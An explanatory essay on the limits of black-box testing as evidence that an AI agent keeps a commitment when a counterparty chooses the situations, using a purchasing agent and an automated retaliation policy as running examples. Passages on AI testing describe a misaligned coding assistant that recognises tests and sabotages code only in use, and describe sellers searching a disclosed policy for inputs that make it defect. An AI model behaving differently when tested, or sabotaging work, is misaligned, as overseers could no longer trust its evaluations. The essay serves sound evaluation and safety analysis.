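# Why random testing cannot vouch for a commitment when the other party chooses the situation

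## What is tested, and what a clean record proves

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying goods, answering customers or guarding a network. Its policy is the fixed procedure, today usually a neural network, that turns what the agent receives into an action. The owner may attach a commitment to the policy, which is a stated rule that the policy must follow in every situation the rule covers, and may offer test results as evidence that it does. Even after thousands of tests without a failure, the strength of that evidence depends on who chooses the situations the agent meets afterwards, because the ordinary statistics of testing assume that nobody with a stake in the outcome chooses them.

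Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to buy supplies and commits it never to pay above a fixed limit per unit. The firm publishes the agent's policy so that anyone can run or inspect the network, because a seller who believes in the limit has no reason to hold out for more. As evidence, the firm reports that the agent kept to the limit in all 10,000 simulated negotiations, which the firm drew at random from its records of past deals. But from now on, the sellers will write the messages and contract terms that the agent reads.

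A policy that outsiders can run or inspect in this way is a *disclosed policy*. A *situation* is everything the policy receives before it acts, which for the buying agent includes the product, the price list, the seller's messages and the terms on offer. The *counterparty*, here the seller, deals with the committed agent and can influence which situation arises. A *defection* is any action that breaks the commitment, even by mistake. An agent that misreads a surcharge and pays over the limit has defected, and so has one with a hidden rule to overpay. The situations in which the policy defects make up its *defection set*, written B.

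The firm draws its tests from a *test distribution*, D, which sets the probability of each situation. D covers both the product and the behaviour of the program that plays the seller. Each of the 10,000 negotiations is a *black-box test*, meaning that the firm observes only what the policy does on a chosen input.

Agents of this kind are already in use at scale, according to *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which presents a test bed for negotiating agents. In an earlier experiment with agents close to the buying agent, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over cars, electronic devices and houses. Each buyer was given a budget and told to accept only deals within it. Overall, the rate of overspending ranged from 0.36% of cases (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B). The models are old by now, so the rates are a poor guide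 to current agents, but the breaches depended on the budget. No model overspent when the budget equalled the retail price or exceeded it by a fifth, and all the breaches came at lower budgets. A tester who had drawn only the higher budgets would have reported a clean record for all nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B.

A *violation rate*, the probability of defection in a randomly drawn situation, therefore means nothing until someone names the distribution.

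### Who gains from a breach

Most testing deals with failures that nobody wants. When a driverless car crashes, the maker and the passenger both lose, and no one designs the road to cause a crash. A commitment limits what one party may do in its dealings with another, and the other party often gains when the commitment fails.

Every unit that the agent buys above the limit brings the seller money that the commitment was meant to withhold. Deterrence creates a similar incentive. If an organisation publishes an automated policy of retaliating against any intrusion into its network, an attacker who studies the policy wants to find a case in which the retaliation does not come, and needs only one. The owner may also back the commitment with a bond, a deposit that the owner forfeits on a breach. The holder of the bond can claim it after even a harmless breach, and so might go to some trouble to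 make the agent overpay by a cent.

*From Chats to Markets* lists likely misuses of negotiating agents, including adversarial buyers who exploit contract loopholes and sellers who profit from knowing more than the other side. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, sellers put pressure on buyers even though no one had planned an attack. The seller agents were told to maximise profit, and some asked early on for the buyer's budget. Many buyers disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the sellers then set their offers at that figure, sometimes above the list price. Those purchases stayed within budget and so broke no commitment of the kind considered here, but they show how readily one side's messages influence the other side's agent.

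### The zero-failure bound

Set the seller's interests aside for the moment and ask what the firm's 10,000 tests prove on their own terms. The calculation needs *i.i.d. sampling*: the tester draws each situation independently of the others and from the same distribution. Write e for the violation rate under D. A single test passes without a defection with probability 1 − e, and n tests in a row all pass with probability (1 − e)^n. Now choose a small error probability d, commonly 0.05, and find the rate at which a clean record would be just that improbable:

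(1 − e)^n = d, so e = 1 − d^(1/n).

Any policy with a higher violation rate than this would produce a clean record with probability less than d, so a tester who sees a clean record can rule out all higher rates at confidence 1 − d. This rate is the *sampling bound*, an upper limit on the violation rate under the test distribution at a stated confidence.

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. With d = 0.05 the equation becomes n × ln(1 − e) = −2.996. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e, so e ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. For smaller samples the exact formula is just as easy to use. Carter and Woolson (*Statistical design considerations for pilot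 studies transitioning therapies*, 2004) applied it to early trials of new treatments: if seven patients on a chemotherapy drug take an added protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate of hearing loss is below 31% at 90% confidence. That is a weak statement, and they warn against calling a treatment harmless on such evidence.

For the buying agent, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, or three negotiations in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.00046.

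Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulates how often a flawed system passes a test of a given size by luck. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases almost never gets through 10,000 tests without failing. One that fails once in 10,000 cases gets through 37% of the time, and one that fails once in 100,000 gets through 90% of the time. A clean record over 10,000 tests is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence about very rare ones, which take proportionally more tests to rule out.

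If the agent had overpaid in a few of the tests, the firm could still have stated a bound. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which the probability of seeing k failures or fewer in n tests equals d; for k = 0 this reduces to the formula above. One overpayment in 10,000 tests raises the 95% limit to about 0.00047, two raise it to 0.00063, and ten to about 0.0017. The more familiar method, an average with a margin of error from the bell curve, is unsuitable here because with no failures the margin shrinks to zero, as if the violation rate were known to be exactly zero. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies that the tester cannot look inside, uses Clopper–Pearson because it is exact for any finite number of tests.

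Many agents can act differently in the same situation. A language model usually samples its answer from a range of likely ones, so it may refuse an offer today and accept the same offer tomorrow. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) writes f(x) for the probability that the agent fails when it starts from situation x, taken over every chance event the tester does not control. It defines the agent's overall failure probability as the average of f(x) over randomly drawn situations. The sampling bound applies unchanged to that average, provided that each test draws a new situation and new randomness for the agent.

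However, an average violation rate of 0.0003 may mean that the agent overpays with probability 0.0003 whatever the seller writes, or that it overpays every time in three situations out of 10,000 and never otherwise. A clean record fits both agents equally well. A seller gains nothing by choosing the offer carefully against the first agent, but can make the second overpay on every attempt with one well-chosen offer.

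When a policy is random, its test results also depend on its settings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes Clopper–Pearson intervals for harmful outputs at two values of the temperature, which controls how widely a model samples among possible answers. A bound from one temperature does not apply at another, so if the firm tests its agent at a low temperature and deploys it at a higher one, it has tested a different policy from the one it deploys.

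### What the bound covers

Chance enters the claim in two places. The 95% refers to the firm's random draw of 10,000 test situations. A tester who repeats the whole procedure many times will state a limit below the true violation rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. The 0.0003 refers to the next situation, if it also comes from D. The bound limits D(B), the probability that a draw from D lands in the defection set B. It does not show that B is empty, where B lies, or how many situations B contains. B could include every offer with a particular odd clause about currency conversion, an enormous number of possible offers, and still have almost no weight under D because past sellers never wrote such a clause.

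The 95% is easy to misread as the probability that the violation rate is below 0.0003. Calculating that probability would require estimating, before the tests, how likely various rates were. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to limit false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, states this explicitly and adds that the bound does not predict zero errors in use. It also requires that the tester fix the system and the number of tests before seeing any result, and that the test cases be independent of the data used to build the system. This last condition should worry the buying firm. If the agent trained on the same past deals from which the firm later drew its tests, it may do well on those deals because its training included them.

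Testing also requires a way to detect breaches. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, another language model, GPT-4o, read each exchange to extract the latest price and judge whether the buyer had accepted. If the buying agent agrees to a price under its limit but also to a handling fee, that may or may not count as a breach, and the test result depends on what the checker counts. If the checker reads only the headline price, the bound of 0.0003 applies only to headline prices.

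*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, is a good model for how to word a clean record. Its safety test found no false admissions among 20 components. Under the heading "Safety is an upper bound, not a zero count", the protocol reports this as an upper limit of 0.1391 on the false-admission rate at 95% confidence, against a tolerance of 0.20 fixed beforehand. It restricts the claim to the sampling frame, with no guarantee for classes of component that the test never included.

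The sampling bound is still useful. Suppose the firm deals only with sellers who send the same offers to every customer and neither know nor care that an agent reads them. If next year's 2,000 purchases come from the same mix as the past ones, the bound limits the expected number of overpayments to 0.6. An insurer who also knows the most that one overpayment can cost can price the risk. The violation rate alone is not enough, because it ignores the size of each breach. The same bound allows up to a 45% chance of at least one overpayment during the year, so a buyer who hears "10,000 tests, no failures" and expects none has misunderstood the result. Dismissing the record would be an equal mistake, because by Kaur's calculation, about 9,200 clean tests shift the odds by a factor of 100 away from a failure rate of one in 1,000 and towards one in 2,000.

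### Dependent tests and reused tests

Two common practices spoil the bound while leaving the record looking exactly as before.

One is to count dependent tests as independent. Suppose the 10,000 negotiations are really 25 variations on each of 400 past deals, with different wording and quantities. If the agent handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the other 24, so they add less information than 24 new deals would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. For 25 tests per group and a correlation of only 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4. The 10,000 negotiations then carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to roughly 0.001. Kaur treats substituting the smaller number into the bound as a rough guide and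 recommends modelling the correlation directly. In the extreme case, where all the variations on a deal pass or fail together, the firm has effectively run 400 tests and its bound is 0.0075.

The draws are independent if the firm picked its negotiations at random, with replacement, from the 400 deals. But D is then the pool of 400 deals, and the bound of 0.0003 applies only to further draws from that pool. For deals outside the pool, the relevant sample size is the number of separate deals the firm sampled.

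Corrections of this size occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for grouping on published language-model tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one. Miller also points out that a random policy's repeated answers to one question are not independent draws. Running the buying agent 25 times on the same offer improves the estimate of f(x) for that offer but gives the firm little information about other offers. *CORE-RL* achieves independence by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode.

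The other practice is to reuse a test set after repairs. Suppose the agent overpaid twelve times in its first run through the 10,000 negotiations. The engineers studied those twelve cases, changed the agent and ran the same negotiations again, this time with no breach. The repair may have removed a general weakness, or it may only have made the agent recognise those twelve offers, and the repeated test cannot distinguish the two. The derivation of the bound requires a policy chosen without reference to the test set, but the engineers used the test results to repair this one.

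Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in self-improving systems in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program, and various acceptance rules decided which to keep, always using the same evaluation set. The researchers then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 examples held back from the process. Under the existing rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes were not improvements. Their own rule reduced this share to zero. Under that rule, the proposing model received only the identity of the accepted change, if any, and never the scores or individual cases. The rule also required stronger evidence as the rounds went on, so that the error probabilities over all possible sequences of decisions added up to no more than the stated total.

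The buying firm could use this accounting if its engineers learned only that an attempt had failed, not which negotiations went wrong, and made their repairs from other data. Dividing the 5% error probability over the attempts as Sun and colleagues do leaves about 0.4% for the third, so a clean third attempt supports a modestly weaker bound, about 0.00055 instead of 0.0003. Where simulated negotiations are easy to generate, though, drawing 10,000 fresh ones is simpler and lets the engineers study every failure they find.

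A related practice is to stop testing when the results look good. A policy with a violation rate of 0.0003 passes about one in twenty runs of 10,000 tests, so a firm that keeps drawing new sets until it has a clean one to publish will need about twenty sets on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem, in which an auditor chooses the next case and decides when to stop based on the results so far. With ordinary methods, an auditor who keeps checking will eventually see a statistically significant result even if the system is sound. The paper replaces the usual test with a running bet against the claim that the system is sound. If the claim is true, the auditor's stake does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%, whichever cases the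 auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops.

With this method, an auditor can search for failures and still report a valid error rate, sometimes after as few as 20 cases. But the method tests only claims about groups of inputs above a minimum share of the total, which was 5% in the experiments. This limit matters for commitments because a trap that makes up three in 10,000 past situations falls far below any such minimum. In the simulations, weak auditing strategies also passed systems that had a real failure mode. Zhou and colleagues note that the verdict was correct about that audit, but that readers could easily mistake it for a verdict on the system.

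### When a valid record misleads

Suppose the firm has tested the agent properly, with independent draws, a fresh test set and a reliable count of breaches, and the violation rate under D is below 0.0003. The agent may still overpay far more often than that once it starts work, for three reasons that discussions of testing often treat as one.

Conditions may change because prices rise, the firm moves into a new line of products, or a supplier rewrites its standard contract. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a shift from generous to tight budgets would be enough to turn a spotless record into a poor one. Test sets can also be unrepresentative from the start. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Nobody chooses these mismatches to make the agent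 fail. They may hurt or help its performance, and the firm can track them by drawing new tests from recent deals.

A policy may also behave differently in tests because it recognises them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small model how much this matters. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and will deploy it for 10,000 uses only if no test reveals deliberately insecure code. Before testing, the company puts the odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to sabotage the code, at 50:50. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged the code in 1% of cases, independently each time, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, and a clean record would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. This assumes that the 1% rate is the same in tests and in use. A misaligned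 assistant that can tell the two apart writes secure code in every test and sabotages it afterwards. Its test record is then the same as an aligned assistant's, so the odds stay at 50:50.

Testing works better in a version of the model where the assistant cannot tell tests from use and gains only from defecting in use. Its best strategy is then to defect about once in 1,000 cases, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it inserts ten vulnerabilities on average, so the tests both catch many bad assistants and restrain the rest. But if some real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, the assistant can comply whenever it sees no sign and defect when one appears. It can then pass any number of tests, so adding more does not help.

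A system can behave differently under test without reasoning strategically. Kovařík and colleagues give two examples. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode while they ran. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to select against fast replication by checking the replication rate in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. The natural responses are to make tests more realistic and to use methods that look inside the network.

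A seller profits from an offer in B, so its choices change how often each situation arises. This can happen even if the buying agent treats simulated and real offers identically and the products, prices and sellers are the same as last year. The *density ratio* is how many times likelier a situation is under the counterparty's choice than under the test distribution. If past sellers wrote an offer once in a million deals and this seller writes it every time, the ratio is one million. If the policy is disclosed, the seller can also run the network privately, discard the offers that the agent refuses, and open the real negotiation with one that the agent accepts. Fresh tests from recent deals would not reveal that offer until sellers had begun to use it, and more lifelike tests would not help, because the agent already treats simulated offers as real.

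## How the guarantee is lost when the counterparty chooses

Suppose the buying agent overlooks a surcharge whenever the contract states it in a foreign currency. Past sellers wrote such a contract once in a million deals, so 10,000 random tests would have a 99% chance of missing the flaw, and the agent's failure rate with those sellers is far below the bound of 0.0003. If one seller notices the flaw and puts a foreign-currency surcharge into every contract, the agent will pay over the limit in every deal with that seller.

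The reasoning behind the example is short:

1. The tests limit D(B), here to at most 0.0003 at 95% confidence.
2. Once the agent is at work, the counterparty influences which situations arise, so they come from some other distribution. Call it Q.
3. The violation rate that now matters to the firm is Q(B).
4. Q may put all its weight on one situation. If B contains any situation that the counterparty can bring about, the counterparty can bring about that one every time, and Q(B) is 1 however small D(B) is.

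The firm made no statistical mistake, and its claim about D remains true even as the agent repeatedly fails. Based on the bound, the firm expected at most 0.6 overpayments in a year of 2,000 purchases, but a seller who handles 40 of those purchases can make the agent overpay on all 40.

Machine learning researchers know this problem well. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider programs that classify inputs, such as filters for explicit images, and point out that an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. In one experiment, they trained a program to read handwritten letters, looked for letters it misread, and put many copies of those into the test set. Some programs can decline to classify doubtful inputs, but existing methods determine which inputs to decline before the new ones arrive, so the adversary needs only one misclassified input that the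 program does not decline.

A large gap between D and Q can also arise when nobody, such as a seller, is looking for weaknesses. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. If it snowed on one test drive in 1,000 and snows on nearly all of this owner's trips, snow is almost 1,000 times as likely for the owner as in the tests.

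Newer methods of certifying AI agents have the same limitation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for deciding when they have tested enough. The rule bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure not yet seen, and the bound remains valid even if the developer monitors it and uses it to decide when to stop. The basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same fixed distribution as tasks in use. It can be extended to tests from a different source, such as beta testers, if the developer knows how much likelier each task is in use than in testing, and if this ratio has an upper bound. Each failure is then weighted by its ratio. The buying firm cannot apply these weights, because it would have to know beforehand which offers each seller will write.

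### Most situations and every situation

The commitment never to pay above the limit applies to every offer, whereas the sampling bound covers only most offers, weighted by how often past sellers made them. The difference is small for a buyer who meets offers at random, but a seller who chooses the offer needs to find only one that gets the buyer to pay above the limit.

A clean record of realistic length cannot distinguish an agent with no exceptions from one with very few. Suppose one agent never overpays and another overpays only when a foreign-currency surcharge applies, so that its D(B) is one in a million. The first is certain to pass 10,000 tests, and the second passes them with probability 0.99. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, 10,000 clean tests would raise the probability that we have the flawless agent to only 50.25%. A million clean tests would raise it to 73%,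 and the agent could still have a rarer flaw.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) draws the same distinction between two kinds of claim. Random tests can support a claim about average performance under a stated distribution without any assumption about the model's internal structure. A claim that the model follows a rule, such as adding every pair of numbers correctly, can be false even if the model passes every test, because all its errors may lie in a small region that no test reached. If nothing is known about the model's structure, then for any finite set of test results there is another model that gives the same answers on every tested input and different ones elsewhere. The paper develops this observation into impossibility theorems.

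A system that works in almost every situation can take far less data to build than one that works in every situation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, in some classes of problem, a learner can become robust on all but an arbitrarily small share of altered inputs with no more examples than ordinary learning requires, while robustness on every altered input can require an arbitrarily large number. A seller can take advantage of this difference because "almost every situation" sounds only slightly weaker than "every situation".

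### How much the counterparty has to control

Most counterparties control only part of the situation. The seller chooses the message and the terms, for example, but the firm decides which product it needs and when. Q therefore often lies between D and a single chosen situation, and the test record still has some value if Q stays close enough to D.

The simplest measure of closeness is the density ratio. Let M be its largest value, so that no situation is more than M times as likely under Q as under D. Adding up the probabilities of the situations in B gives

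Q(B) = Σ Q(x) ≤ Σ M × D(x) = M × D(B), where both sums run over the situations x in B.

With D(B) at most 0.0003, a ratio of 10 limits the violation rate to 0.3%, and a ratio of 1,000 limits it to 30%. At a ratio of about 3,333 the limit reaches 100%, so from there on the test record puts no limit on the violation rate.

The inequality holds simultaneously for all distributions Q with ratio at most M. A seller can therefore read the test report, study the network and only then choose Q without affecting the 95% confidence, because the tests have already been drawn. The inequality also holds for an agent that acts partly at random, if D(B) and Q(B) are replaced by the average failure probabilities under D and Q. A firm that can keep M small, for instance by restricting what sellers may write, therefore keeps a meaningful guarantee.

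Without such restrictions M grows very quickly. Suppose the seller can set certain yes/no features of the deal, such as whether delivery is express and whether payment is due in advance, and that past deals split evenly and independently on each. If the seller always chooses express delivery, every express deal becomes twice as likely as before. Each further feature the seller fixes doubles the ratio again. Ten features give M = 1,024 and a limit of 31%, and eleven give 2,048 and 61%. With twelve, M is 4,096 and the limit exceeds 100%, so the bound is useless. Real features are neither independent nor evenly split, but that need not help the firm. If the seller always includes a clause that appears in 1% of past contracts, that alone multiplies the ratio by 100, and a seller who writes free text has far more than twelve choices.

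Running more clean tests lowers the bound on the violation rate only in proportion to their number. To keep the rate below 5% against a seller with ratio M, the firm needs D(B) to be below 0.05/M, and establishing that takes about 60 × M clean tests. For twelve features that is roughly 246,000 tests, which a firm could manage if its simulations take little compute. For thirty features it is about 64 billion.

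The limit is a worst case. A seller who always asks for express delivery because its vans are fast raises M without getting any closer to B. But the test record alone cannot show whether the features a seller controls are related to the agent's flaws.

### Two other measures of distance

Sometimes the largest ratio makes the position look worse than it is. A seller may send the usual offers in nine deals out of ten and an entirely new clause in the tenth. The new clause had probability zero under D, so its density ratio is infinite, yet the seller can add at most one overpayment in ten deals. For such cases the *total variation distance* is a better measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q give to any one set of situations, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. B is one such set, so

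Q(B) ≤ D(B) + TV(D, Q).

Goldwasser and colleagues give an intuitive proof. One can draw a situation from Q by first drawing from D and then changing the result with probability TV(D, Q). The final situation lies in B only if the original did or the change occurred. For the seller with the new clause, the limit on Q(B) is therefore 0.0003 + 0.1, or about 10%. Further testing hardly lowers this limit, because the 0.1 would remain even if D(B) were proved to be zero.

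They also prove the density-ratio inequality for just those situations whose ratio is at most M. Adding back the remaining situations gives a combined limit that holds for any M the tester cares to pick:

Q(B) ≤ M × D(B) + the probability, under Q, of situations with a ratio above M.

The *chi-squared divergence*, written χ², averages the squared density ratio over situations drawn from D and subtracts 1. It can stay moderate when very high ratios are confined to situations that remain uncommon under Q. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products, then gives

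Q(B) ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √D(B).

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, work with a general condition that covers this case and the density ratio together. They require that the probability of any set under the new distribution be at most a constant times the q-th root of its probability under the old one. With q = 1 the constant is M, and a limit on χ² implies the condition with q = 2. A slightly sharper form follows from an inequality that *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy* (2023) derives for arbitrary events:

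Q(B) ≤ D(B) + √(χ² × D(B) × (1 − D(B))).

Because of the square root, halving this limit takes about four times as many clean tests, compared with twice as many for the density-ratio limit.

None of the three measures is best for every seller. The table compares them for three sellers, setting D(B) to 0.0003 and using the sharper chi-squared form.

| What the seller does | Density ratio | Total variation | Chi-squared |
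|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes ten evenly split features in every deal | 31% | 99.9% | 55% |
| Sends usual offers in 90% of deals and an entirely new clause in 10% | no limit | 10% | no limit |
| Deals 99% of the time in goods that made up an eighth of past deals, and 1% of the time makes a kind of offer seen once in 100,000 | 30% | 88% | 7% |

The combined limit is even better for the last seller, at about 1.2% with M = 8, though the firm must know which offers have the high ratios.

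All these formulas need a fact about Q that test results cannot supply. The firm might estimate M from how sellers behaved last year, but a seller can behave differently tomorrow, and has reason to once it finds a flaw. If the seller then sends a one-in-a-million offer every time, the density ratio and χ² are both about a million, the total variation distance is almost 1, and none of the formulas in the table gives a useful limit.

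### Deterrence depends on the weakest situation

The buying agent's commitment fails when a seller gets an overpayment. A commitment to retaliate can fail earlier, when an attacker decides that an attack is worth the risk. Take the organisation with the published policy of retaliating against intrusions. Let g be what an intrusion is worth to the attacker, c what retaliation would cost the attacker, and r(x) the probability that the policy retaliates in situation x. If the attacker keeps the gain either way, an intrusion in situation x pays when

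g > r(x) × c, or equivalently r(x) < g/c.

The attacker can choose the situation, so it makes this comparison only for the one it plans to use, and the average over all possible intrusions is irrelevant.

Suppose an attacker gains g = 100 from an intrusion and loses c = 1,000 if the organisation retaliates, so any probability of retaliation above 10% deters. The policy always retaliates, except when the intrusion comes through a contractor's account during a backup, where it retaliates only 5% of the time. If one in 10,000 simulated intrusions is of this kind, the average probability of retaliation is 99.99%, and the policy has a 39% chance of retaliating in all of 10,000 random tests. An attacker who had to strike at random would expect a net loss of about 900 and would not attack. But an attacker who can choose the contractor's account during a backup expects to gain 100 and lose only 50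 to retaliation, and so attacks. Perfect responses to all other intrusions don't change this calculation. To deter this attack, the organisation has to raise the 5% above 10%, or raise the attacker's loss from retaliation above 2,000.

If the stakes are the same everywhere, the lowest available r(x) determines whether deterrence holds. If they differ, the attacker looks for the situation with the largest g(x) − r(x) × c(x), which may not be where r(x) is lowest. A database worth 800 that the policy defends 60% of the time gives the attacker an expected net gain of 200, which makes it a better target than the contractor's account.

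Security researchers reached similar conclusions about physical targets. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows how to divide a protection budget among several sites against either chance hazards or an opponent. The best plan against chance concentrates the money where it has the most effect, while the best plan against an opponent spreads it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable site. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who sees how the defender has allocated its resources before picking a location, much as someone can study a disclosed policy before acting.

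Cold War strategists also worried that an enemy would test a general threat where it was least credible. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling discusses the argument that American missiles should not all be kept at sea, because an enemy who would never risk attacking California might risk attacking a ship, for which retaliation was less certain. An opponent can also work up to a large attack through small ones. In a passage quoted in *Salami Tactics* (2021), Schelling describes an intruder who begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then gradually increases the intrusion. If an automated policy retaliates only above a certain threshold, the intruder can keep each step just below it.

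An attacker who cannot create the weak situation may be able to wait for it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and by the damage. They imagine conditions that vary from day to day and an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success is high enough. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often. The probability of success therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the attacker's patience. In the network example, the attacker only has to notice when a backup is running and needs no control over the backups.

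### Objections

If the defection set is empty, Q(B) is zero for every Q, and the counterparty gains nothing by choosing. A simple policy may well have an empty defection set. If a few lines of ordinary code block any payment above the limit, an engineer can read them and have good reason to believe that no offer will make the policy exceed it. But that reason comes from the code, and the clean record adds almost nothing to it, as the comparison of the two agents showed. Assuming an empty defection set looks optimistic for language models. All nine models in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues overspent at times without any planned attack, and deliberate searches have found many more failures of this sort.

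A firm might instead broaden its test distribution to include the tricks that sellers could try, which helps. Lee and colleagues note that if one distribution makes up half of a mixture, its density ratio against the mixture is at most 2. By the same reasoning, if a firm lists 50 tricks and gives each of them 2% of its tests, M is at most 50 for a seller who uses any one of them in the same way the tests did. If 10,000 tests find no violations, the violation rate for that seller is at most 1.5%.

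But the firm has to list the right tricks. Wu and colleagues find that the number of tests needed to estimate a model's performance in many environments at once depends on how much the environments overlap. If they overlap well, a single pool of tests can serve nearly all of them. If they have nothing in common, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of environments. In the extreme case, the firm spreads its tests evenly over every possible situation, and a seller who always sends one particular offer has a density ratio equal to the number of situations, which is about a billion with thirty yes/no features. Publishing the test plan may even help a seller, who can then choose a trick that isn't among the 50 on the list. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top because the defender will have prepared for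 them.

The remaining objection is that a seller cannot exploit B without knowing where it lies. This is largely right, and it limits how much the main argument proves. Srivastava considers a defection set scattered at random, so that each situation has the same small probability of belonging to it. Any distribution chosen without information about the set has an expected weight on the set equal to that probability. If the probability is 0.0003, a seller who picks an odd offer blindly has three chances in 10,000 of success, no more than a random test had. The seller needs knowledge, search or luck to bring Q(B) up to 1.

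If the policy is disclosed, a seller can easily search for a defection on a private copy. At a violation rate of 0.0003, random tries drawn from D find one after about 3,333 runs on average. A flaw that occurs once in a million situations takes about a million runs, unless the seller has a better method than random tries. If 1,000 sellers instead each send ten blind offers, the chance that at least one offer works is 95%, and the lucky seller can repeat it or pass it on. A trained network's failures may also cluster among unusual offers, in which case a seller who tries unusual offers will succeed more often than three times in 10,000.

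The best defence also depends on how much the other side can learn. Brown and Cox give the example of an attacker who can strike one of two targets, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at either. An attacker with no further information chooses B, so heavy protection of B saves 540,000 lives on average and light protection of both saves 480,000. If the attacker can instead find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and turns to A if it would not, heavy protection of B still saves 540,000, but light protection of both saves 576,000.

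## What more black-box testing can add

An agent that gets through 10,000 random test negotiations without overpaying has proved little about how it will do against a seller who picks the offer. The firm may respond by running more random tests, extrapolating from the tests in which the agent came closest to overpaying, or choosing each test based on earlier results. Each method can expose flaws that the first 10,000 tests missed. But to establish that the agent never overpays, the firm also needs to know something about how the agent works that test results alone cannot show.

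### More samples

To exclude a failure rate half as large, a tester needs twice as many clean tests, so testing becomes a heavy burden when a single failure does great harm. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that judges the harm of one at-fault accident to outweigh the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By that judgment, its cars do more harm than good if they have such accidents more than once per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident that the rate is lower, the company must drive at least 100 million test miles. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about 300 million miles without such an accident, which would take a thousand cars averaging 30 miles an hour, day and night, about 14 months. If a car has an accident and the engineers change the software in response, the company has to start counting again.

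Simulated negotiations are cheaper than test driving. At a cent each, the firm could run three million for $30,000 and have a 95% chance of exposing a foreign-currency flaw that comes up once in a million deals. For $3 million it could run 300 million and, if none failed, conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million. But a seller who fixes thirty evenly split features of the deal makes that kind of deal about a billion times as common as in testing. Multiplying the bound by this density ratio gives a number above one, so the bound doesn't limit the failure rate against that seller.

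Simulation can also be slow. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid figures to stand without falling, and the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used, to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once. When the researchers used random tests to look for the most reliable of 50 versions of an agent, 36 never fell, so the results gave no reason to choose one of those over another.

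An agent that acts partly at random also needs repeated tests in the same situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests.

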